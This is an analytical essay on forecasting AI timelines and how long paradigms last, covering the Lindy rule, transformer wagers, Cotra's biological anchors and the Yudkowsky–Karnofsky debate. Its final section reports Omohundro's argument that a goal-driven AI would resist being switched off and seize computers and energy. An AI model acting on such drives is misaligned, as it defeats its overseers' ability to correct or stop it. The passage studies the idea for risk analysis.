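No general table gives the chance that a technology will be replaced within ten, twenty or thirty years. Forecasters have had to use curves fitted to past replacements, or the technology's age alone. Both methods can lead them to predict replacement too early, the opposite of the Atomic Energy Commission's error.

### Replacements that came too early

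Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for a single market. If f is one source's share of the world's energy and t is the year, their model is

log[f ÷ (1 − f)] = αt + β

where α and β are constants, which two data points are enough to fix. Plotted this way, each source rises along a straight line, levels off, and later falls along another. A new source took about a hundred years to get from 1 percent of the market to 50 percent.

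The model fitted the past very well. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic used only data from 1900 to 1920 and extended the curves to 1970, the largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, despite a depression and a world war. They wrote that it was as though the energy system "had a schedule, a will, and a clock". They also projected the curves into the future, but called these projections exploratory.

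| Projection made in 1979 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power supplies 6 percent of the world's energy in 2000, or perhaps 10 | About 6 percent |
| Coal disappears fairly rapidly | About a quarter of commercial energy in 2000, and still about a quarter in 2023 |
| Oil has almost gone from West Germany by 2000 | Nearly 40 percent of united Germany's energy in 2000 |
| Solar, geothermal and fusion energy stay negligible for 50 years | Right so far about fusion and geothermal, wrong about solar |

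The nuclear projection was far better than the AEC's. But the model assumed that once a source began to decline, it would keep declining at a steady rate whatever else happened. Coal did not keep declining, and the world burned more than twice as much of it in 2024 as in 1979.

Marchetti later noticed that coal and gas had departed from their trend lines in about 1975, and blamed laws that kept natural gas out of power plants. Those laws can't be the whole explanation, because the old pattern did not return after the United States repealed its law in 1987. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) dates the change to the mid-1980s, when the main sources settled into fairly constant shares. Modis (2024) fitted the same kind of model to data since 1965 and found coal and oil together slowly losing share to gas and renewables, a very different pattern from that of the previous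 hundred years. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had assumed that fuels would keep replacing one another in the same way, though not that any one fuel would last.

Amory Lovins made a different mistake in a 1976 Foreign Affairs essay, which described a path on which small-scale renewable sources would supply about a third of American energy by 2000. He offered the path as a choice the country could make, but the country mostly didn't make it. All renewables together supplied about 6 percent of American energy in 2000, mostly from hydroelectric dams and wood. Lovins still forecast total energy use better than almost anyone else in the 1970s.

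Supporters of fusion have been making premature predictions for longer. The physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the 1955 Geneva conference, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration power plant by about 2000, but never provided the money. No fusion plant sells electricity today. A new technology has to be adopted for some use before it can displace the others used for the same purpose, and both Lovins's readers and fusion's backers could easily overlook that step.

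The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology encourage this mistake, because they record when people invented things and neglect what people went on using. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses, which pulled most of its infantry's guns and supplies. Steam no longer drives most ships, trains or farm machinery, but steam turbines still generate about half of the world's electricity. Edgerton is writing about continued use, however, while the persistence probability is the chance that a technology stays dominant. People still build sailing ships, for example, but sail stopped carrying most of the world's cargo more than a century ago.

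### The Lindy estimate

A *Lindy estimate* uses only something's age to predict how much longer it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott worked out the reasoning on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) bases this reasoning on the assumption that we are not observing at a special time.

Suppose something has lasted T years so far and will last L years altogether. If we come across it at a random moment in its life, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It will last at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + t). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has exactly that probability of being so small, so

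P(at least t more years) = T ÷ (T + t)

If we observe a technology at a random point in its period of dominance, and it has dominated for T years so far, it has an even chance of dominating for at least another T years. It has a 25 percent chance of lasting less than T/3 more years and a 25 percent chance of lasting more than 3T. Gott applied this reasoning to the Berlin Wall when it was eight years old, telling a friend that it had a 50 percent chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

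Gott later tested a wider range, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age, which should be right 95 percent of the time. It was right for about 94 percent of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. Of the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows open that day, 42 had closed by 2016, and the range was right for all 42 (Ord 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). But a range this wide is likely to include the right answer. For the transformer, now nine years old, it runs from twelve more weeks to 351 more years.

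The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's derivation is a mistake. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. But once we know a particular thing's age, he argues, we should use what we know about things of that kind:

P(at least t more years) = share of such things that last T + t years ÷ share that last T years

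In 1999 Caves tried to settle the matter by offering Gott a bet on each of the six dogs in his department that were over ten years old. He bet $1,000 per dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott refused, and all six dogs were dead by 2008. Gott answered that the formula applies to a dog chosen at random, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition.

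Ord's analysis explains how both can be right. If we made a Lindy estimate for every dog in every year of its life, half the estimates would be too long and half too short. But we know roughly how long dogs live, so we can tell that many would be very wrong. Caves accepts the formula where nobody can identify a natural time scale, and it isn't obvious that a basic approach to AI has one.

Ord also gives a justification that doesn't assume we are observing the technology at a random moment. Suppose a technology faces the same risk of replacement every year, but we don't know how large that risk is. Each year it survives is evidence that the risk is small, so the longer it has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue, even though the risk itself hasn't changed. If we start by treating every level of risk up to some maximum as equally likely, the resulting forecast comes close to Gott's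 formula after enough years.

### Transformers at nine, deep learning at sixteen

In May 2026, Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who say that large language models (LLMs) can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that AGI must therefore be too far off to worry about. He granted the first claim for the sake of argument, but not the second.

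He dates transformers and LLMs to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, which makes them nine and sixteen years old. The median wait for another advance as big as the transformer is then nine years, and for one as big as deep learning sixteen. To find when the chance reaches 25 percent, we need

t ÷ (T + t) = 1/4, so t = T/3

which gives three years for transformers and a little over five for deep learning. Alexander points out that this is about as soon as people who think LLMs are sufficient expect AGI anyway.

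These figures are for the arrival of any major new idea. If AGI needs a particular idea, the chance of having it within three to five years is below 25 percent, because the next major idea might be a different one. A new idea also needs time to take over. The transformer appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT, which made it famous, came out in late 2022. Alexander expects the next delay to be shorter, because most of those five years went into building larger models, and the computers for that now exist.

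Alexander also argues that forecasters may be able to ignore the change of paradigm. He thinks leading laboratories won't risk a new approach while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he expects the laboratories to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, find one that works, and continue from the same level at the same rate. This could happen, since computing power kept improving through several changes of device. But Alexander gives no example of a laboratory switching that quickly, and nuclear engineers' forecasts in the 1970s turned out wrong even though they had several alternative reactor designs available.

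### Choosing a start date and a level

The result depends heavily on when we start counting. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, but it became the dominant approach only after 2012, when a deep network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers were training networks with several layers much earlier, and Alexander's timeline includes an early example, the multi-layer perceptron, in 1967. The table shows what the formula gives in 2026 for each starting date.

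| Technology and starting year | Age | Time until the chance of replacement reaches 25 percent | Chance it lasts 10 more years | Chance it lasts 25 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 47% | 26% |
| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 | 5 years | 58% | 36% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 62% | 39% |
| Deep learning, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 86% | 70% |
| Neural networks, 1957 | 69 | 23 years | 87% | 73% |

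An estimate of the probability that a technology will stay dominant should be based on how long it has already been dominant. Neural networks spent most of their 69 years as a minor method, and in the 1980s planners preferred expert systems. Counting from 1957 is reasonable only for estimating how long people will keep using neural networks at all.

However, measuring a technology's age from when it became dominant makes it harder to satisfy Gott's assumption that the observer is not looking at a special time. Gott would not use the formula at a wedding, because guests come to see a marriage begin. People began asking how long deep learning would last because it had recently become so successful, so they may also be looking at a special time.

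How broadly we define a technology matters as much as when we say it began. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a blog post that applies the rule to the wheeled huts Victorians used for swimming, treats the problem of definition as a shallow objection that more careful wording can fix. For AI, however, the definition determines the answer. If we ask about LLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer, which Alexander dates to 2024, the formula gives a 25 percent chance of replacement within eight months.

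Ord shows that the rule can hold for a group without holding for each member. Radioactive isotopes taken together follow it because the less stable ones disappear first, but a single isotope does not, because its atoms are equally likely to decay at any age. Similarly, network designs in general may follow the rule while the transformer's own risk of being replaced does not depend on its age.

The formula is also only one of several. One version in Ord's survey, in which the average remaining life equals the present age, implies a 25 percent chance of losing transformers within about seventeen months. Another, in which a technology's health drifts up and down at random until it hits zero, implies the same chance within seven years. Alexander's three years falls between the two, but nothing about AI was used to choose it.

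### What the formula leaves out

The Lindy estimate treats a year in which a few hundred people look for a better method the same as a year in which a hundred thousand do. Alexander notes that later discoveries are usually harder, but a growing field has more people to make them, so the time between big advances tends to stay about the same. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to contribute to it, he expects the next paradigm sooner than the Lindy estimate suggests.

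Measuring age in research effort instead of years shows how much this might matter. If cumulative effort doubles every two years, the chance of replacement reaches 25 percent after about ten months, when the total has grown by a third. The survival of transformers from 2020 to 2026 counts against this version, because effort would have grown about eightfold in that time, leaving them only a one in eight chance of surviving.

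Some of the people best placed to judge are now looking for a successor. 虎嗅's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google to lead OpenAI's research on new designs. It also describes a growing view in the industry that enlarging transformers alone brings diminishing gains, and that they are poor at keeping track of a changing situation. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Jerry Tworek, once one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), has concluded that it has not led to AGI and has left OpenAI to work on the next generation of designs.

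Other pressures make the transformer hard to replace. In an interview with Chris Potts, the computer scientist Sasha Rush described a loop (Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*): transformers work, so chipmakers build hardware to suit them, which makes transformers cheaper to run and rivals harder to try. Training a very large model also takes years of planning and a lot of money, so the people in charge avoid big changes. Rush thought this might be bad for the field in the long run, even if it was the quickest way to larger models.

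Past replacements of the technology used for a single task are also some evidence, though there are few of them. Google Translate relied mainly on statistics about phrases from 2006 to 2016, and then on recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. By 2020, transformers had replaced the recurrent network in the half of the system that reads the original sentence. The fully recurrent design lasted about four years, but Google Translate has used deep learning since 2016, so a broad category of technology can last much longer than a specific design within it.

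### What AI researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. The report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and handling cases unlike the training data.

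The survey did not ask whether deep learning will be replaced, although people often cite this figure as evidence that most experts expect it to be. The 76 percent would include both someone who thinks AGI needs deep learning plus a better memory and someone who thinks neural networks are a mistake. The phrase "current AI approaches" also doesn't specify how broadly to define an approach, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models. The respondents could all be right even if AGI is developed directly from today's LLMs.

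The best-known critics disagree about what has to change. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". He wants machines to learn about the world directly, but he expects them to use deep learning. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver argue that major progress now depends on data an agent generates by acting in its environment. Learning from that data would replace learning from human text, but could leave deep learning in place. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects that AGI will need explicit symbols and rules as well as deep learning. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who worries about AI's dangers, expects a different kind of AI that learns more as the brain does.

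So LeCun's and Sutton's arguments count against LLMs but not against deep learning, and even Marcus would keep part of deep learning. Alexander goes further and argues that AGI will very likely use some sort of neural network, because the human brain is one. But brains and artificial networks differ in many ways, so his argument shows only that neural networks in the broadest sense can produce general intelligence, not that they are the only or quickest route to it.

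The usual reply to the critics is that LLM-based systems keep improving. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 as 41.3 percent. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that LLMs were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, a judgment that now looks badly out of date.

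Some of the weaknesses the critics describe remain. That same November, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reported its tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and in research the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts. The gains make it less likely that anyone will abandon LLMs in the next year or two. They are weaker evidence about what AI will be built on in 2045, since valve computers were also improving quickly just before transistors replaced them.

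### Bets that are about to fall due

Rush has a public wager on the transformer with Jonathan Frankle, another computer scientist. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most standard language tests when 2027 begins, and Rush bet against it, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market about the wager.

Rush took the bet partly because he hoped someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically better. He was impressed by S4, a *state-space model*, which keeps a running summary of its input so far, whereas a transformer uses *attention* to compare each word with the others. While preparing a talk, he had also found that almost nothing essential about the transformer had changed in five years, and he wondered whether that could continue for another five. By October 2022 he expected to lose, because of the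 caution and the hardware loop he described to Potts.

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus cover the same topic. In July 2020, Barnett asked about December 2025 in *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*. In May 2024, the users will_aldred and elifland asked about the date of the wager in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*. The later probabilities in the table are those Metaculus showed in August and November 2025. The last column gives the Lindy estimate on the same date, counting from the transformer's publication in June 2017.

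| Will transformers still lead in... | Date of estimate | Forecasters | Lindy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025? | October 2024 | 85% | 87% |
| | August 2025 | 90% | 96% |
| | November 2025 | 94% | 99% |
| January 2027? | October 2024 | 72% | 77% |
| | August 2025 | 92% | 85% |
| | November 2025 | 98% | 88% |

In October 2024 the forecasters' estimates were very close to those from a formula that uses no information about AI. A year later the forecasters put the chance that transformers would last until 2027 much higher than the formula did, presumably because they could see that no rival was close. Only 13 people forecast the 2027 question in 2024 and 19 in late 2025, so a few newcomers could have shifted the result.

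Transformers and their close relatives still led in December 2025, so the answer to the first question, taken literally, is yes. In June 2026, Huxiu (虎嗅) still described nearly all the leading models as based on the transformer. The wager has less than four weeks to run, and Rush will almost certainly lose.

The Lindy estimate would have done poorly if someone had used it when Barnett wrote the question. Transformers were then three years old, and the formula would have given them only a 37 percent chance of lasting until December 2025. It can easily predict replacement too early when a technology is young. The transformer's survival is a single case and doesn't refute a probability of 37 percent, but it is a reason to be careful with the three-year figure that Alexander derives in the same way.

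### When a hybrid counts as a transformer

Frankle's likely win will show less than it seems to, because today's transformers differ considerably from those of 2022. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, recalls that Meta's Llama models were a clean stack of repeated transformer blocks. Newer models mix several more efficient kinds of attention and send different words through different parts of the network. Barber contrasts Llama 3 with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which also includes state-space layers.

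Designers build such hybrids because ordinary attention needs a lot of computation on long texts. It compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The work in a state-space layer grows only in proportion to the text's length, but the layer keeps a running summary, which can lose details. A hybrid uses a few attention layers to look up details and layers that need less computation for the rest.

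Whether a hybrid counts as a transformer depends on the definition. Jamba, a hybrid from 2024, has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to be the main way information passes between words, so Jamba probably doesn't qualify. For Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, a question about the end of 2024 that resolved to no, a replacement had to contain no self-attention. If everyone had switched to Jamba, the transformer would probably have been replaced under the first definition but not under the second.

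The wager's wording, "Transformer-like", is looser than either. One trader on Manifold said that hybrids such as Jamba would count, with conditions. Rush reportedly accepts models that divide their work among several specialized sub-networks, as long as those are transformers. Some state-space layers can be rewritten mathematically as a simple form of attention, so a generous judge could count almost any likely successor as Transformer-like.

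Traders on Manifold give a 51 percent chance that the first AGI will be a transformer. That is far below the 98 percent for January 2027, mainly because AGI may arrive much later, but also because the two questions use different definitions. Neither definition suits most forecasts about AI. A forecast of how quickly the cost of processing long texts will fall depends on how much ordinary attention is left in the model. A forecast that extrapolates the growth of computing power used in training, as many AGI timelines do, could hold even if attention disappeared entirely, provided the new design improved with scale at about the same rate.

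## AI timelines: a forecast that assumed deep learning and said so

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called AI with that much impact *transformative AI* (TAI), and people who discuss her forecast usually treat it as roughly the same thing as AGI. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, assuming it would be trained with the deep learning methods of the day. She stated that assumption and put a number on each step, so we can now compare some of the numbers with what happened.

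### From the brain to a date

Cotra treated *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as the main obstacle. She asked how much a transformative model would need and when someone could afford it. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had needed about 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody knew what a transformative model would need, so Cotra made estimates from biology. She put the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second and assumed that an artificial equivalent would need ten times as many. If such a network had the same proportions as existing ones, it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts. Her formula was

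training compute = F × H × KP^α

where F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience and P is its number of parameters. K and α are constants taken from theory and existing models, and KP^α is the number of trials a model of that size needs. H is the *effective horizon*, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that is learning to predict the next word finds out in about a second, but one that is learning how to acquire new skills might need months. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

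With a horizon of 30 seconds and about one trial per parameter, the formula gives

10^16 × 30 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^32 FLOP

and a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much.

Cotra made two further estimates without this formula. The first started with the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs by age 32. She raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, had learned from about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. For the second, based on evolution, she multiplied the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25, her estimate of how many operations all the nervous systems alive at one time perform each second. She treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm.

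The weights in the table are Cotra's, and the middle estimates come from a summary of her report by Epoch AI.

| Basis of the estimate | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^32 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (up to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
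| Brain-sized network, long horizon (up to decades) | 10^37 | 15% |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Together these rates make *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation, grow about 2.5-fold a year. The wait until a given amount becomes affordable is

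years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

For the medium-horizon network, which Cotra thought most likely, that is log(3 × 10^34 ÷ 10^23) ÷ log(2.5), or about 29 years, which leads to 2049. Her full calculation, which used probability distributions and let some of the trends level off, gave a 10 percent chance of TAI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100.

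### How Cotra allowed for breakthroughs

Cotra distinguished steady improvement of existing algorithms from a "breakthrough", which would turn an impossible training problem into a feasible one. Her halving time of two to three years came from evidence about steady improvement. She allowed a 10 percent chance that even as much computation as evolution had used would not be enough to train TAI with 2020's methods. In that case, she assumed nobody would develop TAI before 2100, which she called somewhat conservative.

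Her calculation had no separate term for a cheaper approach that might replace deep learning. She argued that once developers could afford the deep learning route, somebody would plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one, so her probabilities should if anything be too low. But she also expected delays that the model left out, such as a shortage of suitable training data, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. She thought its probabilities were probably too high for dates like 2025 and too low for dates like 2075, by which time people would probably have found "an entirely different path".

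A change of paradigm could move Cotra's date either way. If researchers abandon deep learning because they have found something cheaper, TAI will come sooner than she calculated, but if they abandon it because it has stopped improving, her calculation loses its basis and TAI may come much later. She discussed the cheaper approach only in the text and included the failure of deep learning in her 10 percent, so her probabilities allow only for delay.

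### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the whole method was worthless. He wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008 without producing human-level AI.

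In Yudkowsky's view, Moravec had carefully forecast the one quantity he could plot on a graph. The date AGI arrives also depends on how much people know about building AI and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge, and nobody can plot either of those. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky argued that comparing computation is no better, because brains and AI systems will use computation as differently as they use energy.

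Yudkowsky also thought this error would predictably make AGI seem too far away. Around 2006, someone had estimated that evolution performed about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and had concluded that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky thought the figure absurdly high as a guide to AGI. He did not yet know that gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through small repeated corrections, would need far less computation than evolution. But he expected people to find a more efficient method, because knowledge about building AI accumulates. He accused Cotra of making the same mistake with gradient descent. If AGI arrived in 2040, he wrote, developers would reach it "via some route that you don't know how to take".

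Cotra's model included better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady halving of the computing power needed for a task could describe their effect. If it did, he argued, someone using only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. If he is right about this case, some new methods make it possible to do tasks that no affordable amount of computing could have done without them.

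Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report for relying on deep learning, but he expected AGI earlier than she did. He thought that either deep learning would produce AGI before about 2030 or researchers would find something better long before 2050. These two scenarios leave out the possibility that deep learning stalls and nobody finds a replacement for decades.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that the report "acts as if" developers will build TAI in one particular way, and that they almost certainly won't. He valued it as a rough upper bound. If by 2060 a developer can afford an enormous training run of the kind Cotra described, and such a run would work, TAI should arrive by then, because anyone with a better method will need less computation.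 Karnofsky put the chance of TAI at 50 percent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

The bound holds only if the enormous training run would work. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called this his real disagreement with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, however large, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, the next model in the series. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of further innovation, would probably be enough. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky, but developers also changed the design and the training, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact claim. Karnofsky admitted that the bound could also fail if developers found it prohibitively hard to set up enough trials of the most important tasks, however much computing they could buy.

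Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would take over by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and Karnofsky suspected that researchers had changed approach more often before 2012 because they were making less progress. He even defended Moravec, arguing that the 1988 prediction of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 was impressive compared with the common view that it was nowhere in sight.

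Karnofsky also saw little case for putting the chance of TAI by 2036 above 50 percent, because every story he had heard about it arriving that early needed several uncertain things to go right. That judgment looks weaker now. The argument for an upper bound doesn't support it, since a cheaper route to TAI could always turn up early.

### What had happened by 2026

Scott Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted, and concluded that AI had improved largely as Cotra assumed, through more computation and more efficient use of it. Her date now looked about twenty years too late, mainly because effective compute had grown much faster than she expected.

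Alexander took his figures from John Crox, who in 2025 compared the assumptions of a successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Tom Davidson had published that successor in 2023. It added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
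| Physical computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. The assumed 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, presumably because Cotra expected unusually rapid growth until 2025. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Most of the rest came from longer training runs, which the models didn't include, and from smaller errors about spending and prices.

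When Crox put the actual growth rates into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to about 2030. In the simple formula, growth of 10.7-fold a year shortens the wait for the medium-horizon network from 29 years to about 11, which gives 2031.

Cotra had taken her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a network that won a contest in 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. Even without Cotra's adjustment, halving every 16 months would have meant that efficiency grew only 1.7-fold a year.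 Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had criticized her for it.

The largest error anyone has found in the forecast was about deep learning itself, the paradigm it assumed. A forecaster in 2020 who worried only about whether deep learning would last would have missed it. The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake about solar power.

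However, "algorithmic progress" is a broad category that can hide changes of method. Alexander counts the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a bend in the trend, but thinks it was too small to be the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. That is reasonable for deep learning as a whole, but a forecaster who had assumed language models that answer immediately would have had to start again.

The estimates of how much compute TAI requires remain mostly untested. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it reached about 10^29 FLOP in 2026, measured against 2020's algorithms. That is more than the estimate based on a human lifetime, but several hundred times less than the next one in the table. Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the time before a model gets feedback in training,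 not the length of the tasks it can later do. Language models learn a great deal from predicting the next word, with feedback after about a second, and can now do work that takes people hours. If anything, that makes her short-horizon estimate more plausible.

The record so far also doesn't show that deep learning will last until AGI. Six years is a short test of a forecast that extended to 2052, and Yudkowsky had allowed that AGI might come from familiar methods if it came by about 2025. Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough. But faster progress also shortens the time that deep learning has to last. Counting from 2012, the Lindy estimate gives it a 78 percent chance of lasting until 2030 but only a 35 percent chance of lasting until 2052. If the corrected date is right, a forecaster can be quite unsure about the long-term future of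 deep learning and still base a forecast on it.

### AI 2027 and the length of tasks

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on what AI systems can do. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In 2025 it reported that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the task length for leading models was close to one day by 2026, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more.

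METR measures function, so its measure would apply equally well to a program with no neural network. The growth rate may not carry over, because every model behind the trend is a language model based on deep learning. Even a change within deep learning may have altered the rate, since the faster doubling since 2024 roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes a little over four doublings, which is about two and a half years at the older rate and a year and a half at the newer one.

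AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, includes new methods in its forecast. In the story, AI systems do much of the research at a fictional company, and by early 2027 they have helped find two major improvements. One lets a model pass richer internal signals to itself in place of written reasoning, and the other helps it learn from its own slow, careful work. Both build on deep learning and speed up progress. Neither of the scenario's two endings has researchers turn to another approach because deep learning has stalled.

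Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since replaced the model behind the scenario with one that draws on METR's trend. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In the scenario, AI reaches a similar level in March 2027.

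## What happened to AI risk arguments when deep learning took over

Many of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic date from before deep learning became dominant. The people who made them had to reason about machines nobody yet knew how to build, and most did not expect the method that later worked. We can therefore check which parts of their arguments survived the change. Most of the claims appear in four texts: I. J. Good's 1965 paper, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a chapter Yudkowsky published the same year, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's book came out two years after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, but deep learning plays little part in it.

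### Claims that named no method

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and the machine would be better at it than people are. He had already predicted this "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Perceptrons are an early kind of neural network, but the argument would apply equally well to any machine that could do design work.

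It does need one more assumption, that improvements don't become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Yudkowsky (2006) discussed this in a draft of the chapter that appeared as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each split atom sets off the splitting of others. If each improvement leads on average to k further improvements, and k is less than 1, the total is

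1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

Here k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process stops, but if k is 1.0006, the process has no limit. Nobody knows the value of k for AI research, and Yudkowsky later called the economics of an intelligence explosion an open problem.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would help it play better, and its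 goal gives it no reason to care whom it harms. Omohundro said it made no difference whether engineers built the system from "neural nets, production systems, theorem provers, genetic algorithms" or anything else.

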